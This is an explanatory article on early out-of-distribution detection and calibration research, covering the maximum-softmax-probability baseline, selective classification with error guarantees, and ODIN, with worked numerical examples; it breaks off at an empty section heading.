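# Out-of-distribution detection and calibration of neural networks in 2017

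## Why classifiers that fail with high confidence became a safety concern

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to "cat" or "lorry", or a scan to a diagnosis. Neural network classifiers usually also give a confidence number, which people readily take for the chance that the answer is right. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and calibration are two lines of research on how far that number can be trusted. Researchers in OOD detection look for a score that separates inputs from the same source as the training data (in-distribution inputs) from inputs that come from somewhere else. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right.

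Out-of-distribution detection and calibration are older than deep learning, but a small group of papers in 2016 and 2017 gave them much of their present form. The practical worry behind those papers was that people are less likely to check a wrong answer when the classifier reports 99% confidence than when it reports 40%.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier network produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits v₁ to vₙ into probabilities:

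P(class j) = exp(vⱼ) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(vₙ))

If three classes have logits 4, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the softmax gives the top class a probability of 54.6/58.3, or 94%. Engineers can soften this result by dividing every logit by a positive number T, called the temperature, before the softmax. At T = 2 the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top class gets 74%. Changing the temperature changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

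Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that small additions to the logits can change the softmax probabilities a good deal, because the exponential grows so fast. The softmax denominator matters more here because it sums over only the known classes, so the probabilities add up to 100% over those classes whatever the input is. A network whose only classes are cat, dog and horse has to divide 100% among the three even when the photograph is of a bicycle.

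Ordinary training on only cats, dogs and horses does nothing to make the three logits for a bicycle nearly equal, as they would have to be for each class to get a probability of about one third. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only their differences. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the top class the same 94% probability as logits of 4, 1 and 0, so softmax can remove a sign that the input fits every class badly.

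Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images that neural networks misclassified with high confidence. The algorithm mutates images at random and keeps any image that scores higher for some class than the previous best. Against a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it needed fewer than 50 generations to produce static-like images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, was harder to fool. Mutating single pixels for 20,000 generations gave a median confidence of about 22%, though images for 45 classes still reached 99%. A second method, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns, raised the median to 88% after 5,000 generations.

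Adding a class for fooling images and retraining cut the ImageNet network's median confidence on newly bred images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same method did not help the MNIST network, even after fifteen rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that classifiers can be fooled because they learn boundaries between classes. The region on one side of a boundary extends far beyond the training images, so a point deep inside it can receive high confidence while resembling none of them. A model of the input distribution, p(x), could assign such a point a low probability, but models of that kind did not yet scale to ImageNet. The algorithm that produced the fooling images was designed to search for high confidence, so the images show that such inputs exist, but not how often a classifier is equally confident about an ordinary unfamiliar photograph.

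### Distributional shift as a safety problem

The worry entered a safety research agenda when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed distributional shift as one of five practical problems concerning accidents. Distributional shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The paper defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design.

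"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses p0 for the training distribution and p* for the deployment distribution. Engineers typically have many labelled examples from p0 and few or none from p*. A satisfactory model should often perform well on p* and give some sign when it is performing badly, so that the system can fall back on cautious actions or ask a person.

Amodei and colleagues were most troubled by failures that gave no warning. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings transcribes noisy ones badly but still reports high confidence, which some of them had observed in their own systems. A wrong diagnosis made with high confidence never reaches a doctor for review. An agent in charge of a power grid could overload it after confidently misjudging demand. Safety checks that rely on a learned component have the same weakness. If a robot uses a vision model to confirm that its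 route is clear, the check may fail in unfamiliar surroundings, and nobody would notice. The paper offers no measurements of this problem, only the experience with speech systems, and mostly discusses possible remedies, many of them from statistics and econometrics.

One remedy assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs differ between training and use but the relation between input and label does not, or p0(y|x) = p*(y|x). Engineers can then weight each training example by p*(x)/p0(x). If noisy recordings make up 10% of the training set and 50% of the recordings in use, each noisy training example counts five times. But if they make up only one in ten thousand training examples, the weight is 5,000 and the estimate depends heavily on a handful of recordings. Amodei and colleagues also objected that nobody can test the assumption without labels from p*. This is a serious defect for safety,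 because engineers would get no warning if the assumption were false.

Engineers can assume that the model family is rich enough to contain the true relation between inputs and outputs. A single model is then best under both the training distribution p0 and the test distribution p*, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from limited data, which engineers can estimate by refitting the model on resampled data. In practice, the family often doesn't contain the true relation. Generative models, which describe how the inputs arise, allow assumptions that are easier to test, such as that the classes change in frequency while each class looks the same, but they are more fragile when the family is wrong.

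Econometricians have long used partially specified models, which specify some features of the data and leave the rest open. A linear regression, for example, can recover the right coefficients even if the distribution of inputs changes, as long as the noise averages zero at every input.

Unsupervised risk estimation, a related idea, comes closest to the detectors of the following year. It aims to estimate a model's error rate on p* from unlabelled inputs alone. This might be possible even when accurate classification is not, because the correct output is then simply a high error rate. It also needs assumptions, such as certain errors being independent of one another.

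Engineers could also train a model on many different sources and hope that, if it coped with all of them, it would cope with a new one. Amodei and colleagues, one of whom had found this to work in speech recognition, still thought it important to stress-test such a model on sources far from the training ones, and to detect situations that the training data did not cover.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" then considers what a system should do after it detects an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. The system could ask a person, but there may be no time, or it may be unclear what to ask. Methods existed for keeping a system within reach of a safe state, but Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that had combined them with OOD detection. An agent that can act might instead gather information, for example by moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room or by first trying a risky chemical reaction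 under controlled conditions.

The list ends with two broader perspectives. Counterfactual reasoning treats a shift as a question about what would have happened in a changed world. The other perspective borrows from software design the idea of a contract, a stated guarantee of what a component will do. Most machine learning systems come with a very weak contract, which guarantees good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical. That condition is hard to check and rarely true.

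As a test of progress, Amodei and colleagues proposed training a speech system on one standard dataset and checking whether it stays well calibrated on noisy and accented speech. The system could transcribe that speech poorly as long as its confidence reflected this, and its performance on the original data should not suffer.

### Earlier work on declining to answer

The idea that a classifier should sometimes give no answer was by then nearly sixty years old. Chow (1957), writing on machines that read printed characters, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. His later paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the optimum rule, which rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is below 1 − t, where t is a chosen threshold. For a given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer inputs. *Reject Options and Confidence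 Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) restates the result that the best t is the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error.

Suppose an error is five times as bad as a rejection. Then t is 0.2, and the classifier should reject any input whose top probability is under 80%. For the earlier logits of 4, 1 and 0, the confidence is 94% at T = 1, so the classifier accepts the input, but 74% at T = 2, so it rejects it. The right decision depends on which confidence matches the true chance of being correct. Chow's rule assumes the true probabilities are known, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that it no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates contain errors. Researchers still use the rule as a reference point. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), on passing inputs to an expert, derives an equivalent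 rule.

Chow also assumed that the designer knows all the classes in advance, which leaves ambiguity as the only reason to refuse an input, as with a smudged character that might be a 3 or an 8. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, the refusal of inputs too unlike the training data, such as a character from another alphabet. Neural network researchers were studying novelty by 1994, when Christopher Bishop, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, named novel inputs as an important potential source of errors in industrial use and described a way to measure novelty. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a statistical model to the normal states of a system and used departures from it to detect epileptic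 seizures in medical recordings.

In open-set recognition, a system must label inputs from known classes and reject inputs from classes absent in training. The usual tests hold out some classes of a dataset. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes OOD detection as commonly taking its unfamiliar inputs from another dataset instead.

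Softmax divides all of the probability among the known classes. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) replaces it with OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class to the 1,000 known ones, so that the probabilities sum to 100% over 1,001 classes. The new class needs no training examples. For each known class, OpenMax averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly, then fits a curve to the largest distances from that average. If a new image is far from the average of a high-scoring class, OpenMax moves part of the image's score for that class to "unknown".

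Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 80,000 images: 50,000 from the known classes, 15,000 from classes absent from training, and 15,000 fooling images from Nguyen's group. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best rejection threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than the plain network. The gain over a simple threshold is modest, particularly as nearly a fifth of the test images were designed to defeat softmax. OpenMax also tended to miss unknown classes that closely resemble a known one, such as another species of shark, and Bendale and Boult kept a confidence threshold as a second check.

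### Ranking inputs and stating honest confidence

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of such detectors. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time but detects no OOD inputs. The usual measure is therefore the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, which is 50% for a detector that scores inputs at random.

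Suppose three in-distribution inputs have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs have confidences of 0.7 and 0.5. Matching each in-distribution input with each OOD input gives six pairs. The in-distribution input has the higher confidence in every pair except the one with 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is five out of six, or about 83%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. In the example, the threshold has to drop to 0.6 to accept all three normal inputs. That also accepts the OOD input at 0.7, so FPR95 is 50%. The figure means little with so few inputs, but it shows how a detector can have a respectable AUROC and a poor FPR95.

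Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, although this matters a lot in use. Given 100 OOD inputs and 100 normal ones, a detector that flags 90% of OOD inputs and mistakenly flags 10% of normal ones raises 100 alarms, of which 90 are right. With 100 OOD inputs and 10,000 normal ones, it raises 1,090 alarms, and only 8% are right. The AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects this difference. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches. A random detector has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives, so interpreting an AUPR requires knowing that share and which group counts as positive.

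All three measures depend only on the order of the scores. If every confidence in the example is halved, to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 against 0.35 and 0.25, the in-distribution inputs still score higher in the same five pairs, so the AUROC is still 83%. But halving ruins calibration, because predictions that had 80% confidence and were right 80% of the time now have 40% confidence. A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated without its confidence separating errors from correct answers, as when it reports 80% for every input and is right on 80% of them.

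Which property matters depends on the use. A hospital that sends the most doubtful tenth of its scans to a specialist needs only the order of the confidences. Dalitz notes that even Chow's rule works with any rescaling of the probabilities that preserves their order, provided the threshold is rescaled in the same way. But when the threshold is set directly from costs, rescaling the probabilities alone can change which inputs the classifier refuses. If every confidence is halved, for example, none can exceed 50%, so a classifier with an 80% threshold would refuse every input.

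## The softmax-confidence baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel

A badly overconfident classifier might still assign lower confidence to its errors and to out-of-distribution inputs than to its correct answers. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tested whether ordinary networks do this. They released the first version of their paper on 7 October 2016, when Hendrycks was at the University of Chicago and Gimpel was at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. The final version appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in Toulon in April 2017. Hendrycks later became director of the Center for AI Safety, and his web page listed the baseline among his contributions.

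### Two tasks and one score

The paper sets two tasks. In misclassification detection, every test input comes from the same source as the training data, and the detector has to predict which ones the classifier gets wrong. In OOD detection, the detector has to predict only whether each input comes from that source.

The baseline uses one score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), to detect both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs. The MSP is the largest softmax probability that a classifier gives for an input. The classifier is trained in the usual way, with no outliers and no extra components. The detector accepts an input if its MSP reaches a threshold and flags it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel varied the threshold over its whole range and reported the AUROC and the AUPR, without recommending a particular value.

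The earlier logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an MSP of 94%, while a second input with logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 has an MSP of 51%. A threshold of 80% accepts the first input and flags the second, but the MSP doesn't show whether the second is ambiguous or novel.

The score predates Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, called it neural network folklore and traced its use for rejecting inputs to papers from 1995 and 2000. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a broad set of experiments, with common tasks and measures, against which other researchers could compare new detectors. They also tried a score that measures how far all the probabilities are from being equal, and found that its results closely followed those of the MSP.

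### Misleading values in a useful order

Hendrycks and Gimpel claim that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, its average confidence was 91%, though something near 10% would have been reasonable with ten classes and no digit to recognise. When the classifier was wrong about a real digit, its average confidence was still 86%.

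The other claim is that these probabilities are still usually lower than those of correct predictions. The AUROC for detecting misclassifications was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in 10 classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). The two claims are compatible because a confidence of 86% is low for a classifier that gives most of its correct answers close to 100%.

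The detector looks less effective when measured by AUPR. With errors as the positive group, the AUPR was 48% on MNIST, 43% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on CIFAR-100. A random detector would score 1.7%, 5% and 21%, so the MSP is still much better than chance. But the AUPR is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, so a person checking the flagged CIFAR-10 images would find, on average, that more than half of them had the right label. The AUROC can be high despite these false alarms because only about 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images are misclassified.

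The MSP's performance also depends on the network. In the first version of the paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 98% on Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 84%. For the final version, they doubled the network's width, changed its activation function, and trained it for 50 passes through the data instead of 31. The average confidence on noise fell to 77% and the AUROC rose to 97%. For CIFAR-100 against photographs of scenes, the AUROC rose from 80% to 91%. Both versions used the same detection score, so differences of this size between two detectors are weak evidence that one is better unless the researchers ran both on the same classifier.

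Both claims held years later for chat language models, a very different kind of classifier. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave multiple-choice questions from five datasets to 14 language models fine-tuned for chat. A language model produces a softmax distribution over possible next words or word fragments, so they used the MSP when the model gave the letter of its answer. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not better calibrated (the correlation was −0.21, indistinguishable from zero).

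The ranking of the MSPs was more useful, particularly for the better models. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 52% for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of the questions correctly, and 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% correctly. Across the 14 models, accuracy and AUROC correlated at 0.83. Plaut and colleagues then let the models decline to answer, with a penalty for wrong answers, and needed only 20 labelled questions to choose a threshold that substantially improved the scores. The models all predate 2025, and the experiment covered only questions with a single correct letter.

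### A test built from existing datasets

Hendrycks and Gimpel mostly took their OOD inputs, or outliers, from existing datasets built for other purposes. For instance, they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs from SUN, which covers 397 kinds of scene. For MNIST, the outliers included handwritten characters from Omniglot and letters in printed typefaces from notMNIST. In other tests, they left some topics out of the training set and used those as outliers, added recorded noise to speech, or generated pure noise. None of the outliers appeared in the training data.

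The table gives a selection of the results, with the average MSP on the outliers next to the AUROC.

| Training data | Outliers | Average MSP on outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 56% | 91% |
| MNIST digits | Omniglot characters | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST letters | 92% | 85% |
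| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| News stories on 40 subjects | 12 held-out subjects | 47% | 95% |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | 5 held-out newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
| Clean English speech | English speech with street noise | 52% | 100% |
| Clean English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

The results range from perfect separation to not much better than guessing. In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel give a rough scale for AUROC values, which they call debatable. On that scale, 95% is excellent, 75% is fair and 61% is poor.

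The 61% comes from part-of-speech tagging, in which a network labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The network learned from *Wall Street Journal* articles, and the detector had to decide whether each word came from the newspaper or from a weblog. Hendrycks and Gimpel marked the weblogs as unusually close to the training data. The tagger's average confidence on them was 93%, and much of that confidence may well have been justified, because words usually play the same grammatical roles in weblogs as in newspapers. Tweets are further from newswire in style, and the AUROC for them was 80%.

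The weak result on newsgroup posts is harder to excuse. A classifier trained on 15 discussion topics has no right answer for a post on a sixteenth, so a detector ought to flag it. Yet when a familiar and an unfamiliar post were paired at random, the unfamiliar one had the higher confidence a quarter of the time. The same design worked better on two collections of Reuters news stories, where the familiar story had the higher confidence in 92% and 95% of pairs.

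Closeness to the training data does not explain every weak result. Gaussian noise looks much less like a handwritten digit than an Omniglot character does, yet the MNIST classifier assigned higher confidence to the noise, and the AUROC was lower (90% for noise, 96% for Omniglot). This fits the explanation that Nguyen's group suggested for its fooling images.

The outliers in these tests also differ in whether the classifier can label them correctly. A scene from SUN generally belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, but a classifier trained on film reviews can correctly label a camera review as favourable. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted both as OOD because neither comes from the same source as the training data.

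The scores also depend on which in-distribution images are included. The paper is inconsistent about this. One passage says the normal group contains all test images, and another says it contains only the correctly classified ones. The printed scores for a random detector fit the second description, because they imply that normal images made up 49% of the mixture when CIFAR-10 was set against noise but only 43% for CIFAR-100, although both test sets contain 10,000 images. Excluding misclassified images makes the task easier because it removes many of the normal images with low confidence. About a fifth of the CIFAR-100 test images were misclassified. If those images ranked no better than chance against the SUN scenes, including them would lower the AUROC from 91% to about 83%.

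### Advice to later researchers

Hendrycks and Gimpel expected others to beat the baseline and advised them on how to show it. They recommended testing a new detector on a variety of tasks and architectures, and suggested MNIST, CIFAR, film reviews and tweets as a basic set. They warned that results on images alone might not carry over to other kinds of data and network. They saw no need for others to copy their networks or match their exact figures, because machine learning systems change. It was enough to compare the new detector with the MSP on the same classifier.

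Hendrycks and Gimpel also asked researchers to report the classifier's accuracy along with the AUROC and AUPR, because a useless classifier can get a perfect AUPR for detecting errors. If a classifier is always wrong, every prediction flagged as an error is one, so precision is 100% at every threshold.

The warning about images was sensible, as the text results proved fragile. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of network to tell positive from negative film reviews and used the MSP to detect text from five other datasets. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers and measured the share of normal reviews flagged by mistake. For the older types of network, including simple word-averaging models like the one behind the 2016 review results, this share was often close to that expected from random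 guessing, and sometimes higher. With newsgroup posts as outliers, it was nearly 100%.

In 2016, the outliers for the film-review classifier were other reviews, and the AUROC was 94% or 95%. The later experiment changed both the training reviews and the outliers, so we can't tell which change caused the different result. But it shows that the high 2016 figures don't hold for text in general. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks such as BERT, which train on a large body of general text before learning the task, always did better than chance, but their confidences on normal and unfamiliar text still overlapped considerably.

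### The abnormality module

In the final part of the paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the abnormality module, a detector they built to show that the MSP could be beaten. It uses more of what the network has computed about an input than just the final probabilities.

Hendrycks and Gimpel first attached a decoder to the classifier. A decoder is a set of layers meant to rebuild the input from the network's internal representation. They trained the classifier and decoder together on normal data, then froze those layers. Next they added a scorer that uses the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. The idea is that a network trained to rebuild only normal inputs will rebuild strange ones badly. They trained the scorer on clean training examples and deliberately distorted copies to output a number for how normal the input is.

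Their main test was on speech. The network received short slices of a recording and had to identify the speech sound in the middle slice. The distorted training examples contained artificial white, pink or brown noise. The test used recordings with real background noise, from places such as airports, restaurants and trains, and a set of Chinese recordings. The average AUROC rose from 80% with the MSP to 97% with the abnormality module. It rose from 68% to 95% for restaurant noise and from 70% to 98% for car noise.

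The MSP did poorly here because the noise hardly affected the classifier, whose error rate was 29.69% on clean speech and 30.43% on the noisy recordings. There was therefore little reason to expect its probabilities to change. The paper's other speech experiment used a recurrent network, which processes a recording in sequence. Background noise more than doubled that network's errors, and the MSP detected the noisy recordings with an AUROC of 98% to 100%.

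The recurrent network outputs a "blank" symbol most of the time, with high confidence, and only briefly outputs a speech sound. These confident blanks obscured the difference between normal and abnormal recordings, so Hendrycks and Gimpel had to remove the blank's logit before computing the softmax to get their good result.

The two speech experiments suggest that the MSP mainly responds to how hard an input is for the classifier, and only indirectly to whether the input comes from a new source. Whether that is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. Hendrycks and Gimpel thought it could be important to recognise an unfamiliar input even when the classifier classifies it correctly. But flagging every such input is wasteful if a system only has to avoid wrong answers. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, made this objection to using outlier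 detectors to decide when a question-answering system should abstain, since such systems often answer unfamiliar questions correctly.

The evidence for the abnormality module is narrower than that for the MSP. Apart from speech, the paper reports results for it only on MNIST, where the average AUROC rose from 93% to 100%. The scorer also had the advantage of training on examples of abnormal input, some of which were related to the test outliers. In the speech experiment, both the training distortions and most of the outliers were speech with added noise. The gain was smaller, from 79% to 90%, on the Chinese recordings, which differed most clearly from the training distortions. Still, the results show that a trained network contains information about unfamiliar inputs that the MSP misses.

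### From a score to an error guarantee

A hospital cannot choose a threshold from a ranking alone. Chow's rule sets the threshold from the losses assigned to an error and a rejection, but those losses are often hard to specify. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv, of the Technion in Israel, gave the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead let the user choose an acceptable error rate and looked for a threshold that would meet it.

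Geifman and El-Yaniv used the same score as Hendrycks and Gimpel, under the name softmax response. Their selective classifier gives the network's answer when the score reaches a threshold and "don't know" otherwise. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a classifier answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 16 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%.

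The simplest way to pick a threshold would be to find one that gives the desired error rate on some labelled examples. But the error rate on a sample can be lower than the true rate by luck. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), allows for this by computing an upper bound on the true rate. Suppose a threshold accepts n examples, of which k are wrong. The bound is the value b that solves

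Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The number δ′ is a small probability fixed in advance. If the true error rate were above b, seeing k errors or fewer would be even less likely.

SGR sorts the labelled examples by confidence and starts with the middle one as the threshold. If the bound is below the target, SGR lowers the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. It repeats this on the remaining half of the candidates, so 5,000 examples take 13 steps. The bound can fail by chance at each step, so SGR divides the total permitted probability of failure, δ, by the number of steps to get δ′. Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001, so the guarantee should fail for at most one in a thousand random sets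 of labelled examples.

They split the standard test images of each dataset in half, chose the threshold on one half and measured the result on the other. On CIFAR-10, the network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered every image. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 79% of the held-out images and got 0.9% of those wrong. On harder datasets, it had to leave many more images unanswered. On CIFAR-100, it could answer only 21% of the images with a 2% target and 60% with a 10% target.

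On ImageNet, ResNet-50 met a 2% error target with 26% coverage. Coverage rose to 59% when an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. The error rate on the held-out half stayed below the bound in every reported case.

They also compared the MSP with Monte Carlo dropout, an uncertainty measure that takes more computation because it runs the network many times with random neurons switched off and measures how much the output varies. The two did equally well on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet the MSP did better, with an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, compared with more than 20% for dropout.

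The guarantee requires a lot of labelled data. In the published NIPS reviews of *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), one reviewer worked out the best case, in which the classifier makes no errors on the accepted examples. With 500 labelled examples and δ at 0.001, the bound is still 1.8%, so SGR can't guarantee a lower error rate and would reject every example if asked to. Two of the three reviewers also wanted a comparison with a simple threshold chosen directly from the sample error rate. One of them expected little difference, because there are thousands of examples and only one number to choose.

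The printed bounds look tighter than the stated δ of 0.001 permits. For the 2% target on CIFAR-10, the threshold accepted about 4,240 of the 5,000 examples used to choose it, and the network misclassified about 68 of the accepted examples (1.6%). With these numbers, the equation gives a bound of about 2.5%, but the printed bound is 1.99%. The results on the held-out images do not depend on this calculation, and they still met the targets.

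Geifman and El-Yaniv thought the most challenging open question was how to train the classifier and the rejection rule together. Two years later, their *SelectiveNet* (2019) described a network that learns both at once and reported a better trade-off between risk and coverage. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still calls the MSP the canonical baseline for predicting a classifier's failures, and *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses SGR among the earlier methods for deciding when a language model should abstain.

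The guarantee also depends on an assumption that is important for safety, which is that the labelled examples and the inputs in use are independent draws from the same distribution. This is the weak contract that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" criticized. A threshold can fail when the assumption does not hold. For example, *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports on a classifier of photographs of the back of the eye, with an MSP threshold chosen to give 95% accuracy. On test images from its own data, the classifier answered 88% of cases with 94.7% accuracy. On two other collections, it answered 67% and 59% of cases, with accuracies of 85.0% and 66.5%. The researchers chose the threshold on validation data without SGR's bound, but the bound would not have protected against a change of source because it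 only covers bad luck in sampling.

The classifier abstained more often on the new collections, so the MSP had partly reflected their difficulty, but it hadn't fallen far enough. Kamath, Jia and Liang had found the same with questions about short passages of text. They trained a system on one dataset and tested it on an equal mix of questions from that dataset and another. When the system used the MSP to decide which questions to answer, it could answer 48% of them while getting 80% of those right. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could have answered 75%.

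Kamath and colleagues attributed the gap to their system being more overconfident on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. It gave some wrong answers to unfamiliar questions higher confidence than right answers to familiar ones, a problem that changing the confidence threshold cannot fix. They trained a small second model to predict whether an answer was right from the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. With 1,600 familiar and 1,600 unfamiliar training questions, this model raised coverage from 48% to 56%, even though the unfamiliar training questions came from a different dataset than the unfamiliar test questions.

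## ODIN: temperature and small input changes

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant) introduced ODIN, short for "Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks", in June 2017, eight months after the MSP baseline. ODIN improved on the MSP without training anything, whereas Kamath and colleagues, three years later, had to train a second model to improve on it. Shiyu Liang and R. Srikant worked at the University of Illinois and Yixuan Li at Facebook.

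Liang, Li and Srikant, who proposed ODIN, saw two problems with retraining a classifier on examples of outliers. The kinds of outlier it might have to include are unlimited, and a network that has to both classify images and detect outliers might need to be far larger. ODIN leaves the trained classifier unchanged. Like the baseline, it uses the largest softmax probability as its score, but it computes that probability at a very high temperature and after a small change to the image.

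### The algorithm

ODIN has three settings: the temperature T, a small number ε (epsilon) and a threshold δ. For each image x it takes four steps.

1. Run x through the network, divide every logit by T and apply the softmax. Call the largest probability S(x; T).
2. Find out for each pixel whether a higher value would raise or lower S, and move the pixel by ε in the direction that raises it. In symbols, x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)), where ∇ₓ is the gradient, the list of slopes of log S with respect to each pixel.
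3. Run the changed image x̃ through the network and compute S(x̃; T) with the same T.
4. Accept x as in-distribution if S(x̃; T) is above δ, and flag it otherwise.

With T = 1 and ε = 0, ODIN is the same as the MSP detector. The full version needs two forward passes and one backward pass for the gradient, whereas the MSP detector needs one forward pass. If ODIN accepts an image, the network classifies the original, not the changed copy, so the detector does not affect its predictions.

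### Why a large temperature changes the ranking

The temperature does not change the predicted class, but it can change which of two images has the higher top probability, and a detector depends on that order.

For example, a three-class network might give one image the logits (6, 5, 0) and another the logits (4, 2, 2). At T = 1, their scores are 0.73 and 0.79, so the second image ranks as more normal under the MSP. At T = 1000, the scores are 0.3341 and 0.3338, so the order reverses.

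To see why, divide the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of the largest logit. The score becomes

S = 1 / Σ exp(−Δᵢ / T)

where Δᵢ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all N classes. The top class has a gap of zero and contributes 1. At T = 1, a class with a gap of 1 adds 0.37 to the sum and a class with a gap of 6 adds only 0.002. The score therefore depends mostly on the closest rivals, and it barely matters whether a distant class is 6 or 20 below the top.

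When T is much larger than the gaps, a Taylor expansion gives exp(−Δ/T) ≈ 1 − Δ/T + Δ²/(2T²). Putting this into the sum gives

S ≈ 1 / (N − (N − 1)·U₁/T + (N − 1)·U₂/(2T²))

Here U₁ is the mean gap between the top logit and the others, and U₂ is the mean of the squared gaps. The U₂ term is divided by T², so it shrinks faster than the U₁ term as T grows, and eventually only U₁ affects the ranking. In the example, the gaps are 1 and 6 for the first image and 2 and 2 for the second. They sum to 7 and 4, so the first image scores higher at large T. The order already reverses at a temperature of about 1.5.

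Liang and colleagues gave a reason why this suits real images. They compared a CIFAR-10 network's logits for a photograph of a dog and for an outlier. The dog's top logit was close to the one for "cat" but far above those for "car" and "truck", much like (6, 5, 0). The outlier had one large logit, but the rest were close together, as in (4, 2, 2). Across their datasets, in-distribution images tended to have a larger mean gap U₁, which raises the score, but also a larger U₂ for the same U₁, which lowers it. A high temperature keeps the effect of U₁ and removes most of the effect of U₂.

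The ODIN paper also proved that the detection error converges to a constant as the temperature T goes to infinity. In the experiments, raising T above 100 made almost no difference.

A classifier with two classes has only one gap per image, so changing the temperature can't change how it ranks images. Because U₁ uses only differences between logits, the score still ignores their overall level, which softmax had discarded. The low score of (6, 5, 0) at T = 1 makes some sense for catching misclassifications, since the top two logits are close. ODIN's score keeps some of this information. On CIFAR-10, one network correctly classified about 98.5% of the test images with the highest 80% of ODIN scores and about 82% of the rest.

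The scores no longer work as confidence estimates. If the top logit of a ten-class network exceeds the others by 10 on average, the score at T = 1000 is 10.09%. Salehi and colleagues point out that calibration also uses a temperature but needs a much lower one.

### What the input change adds

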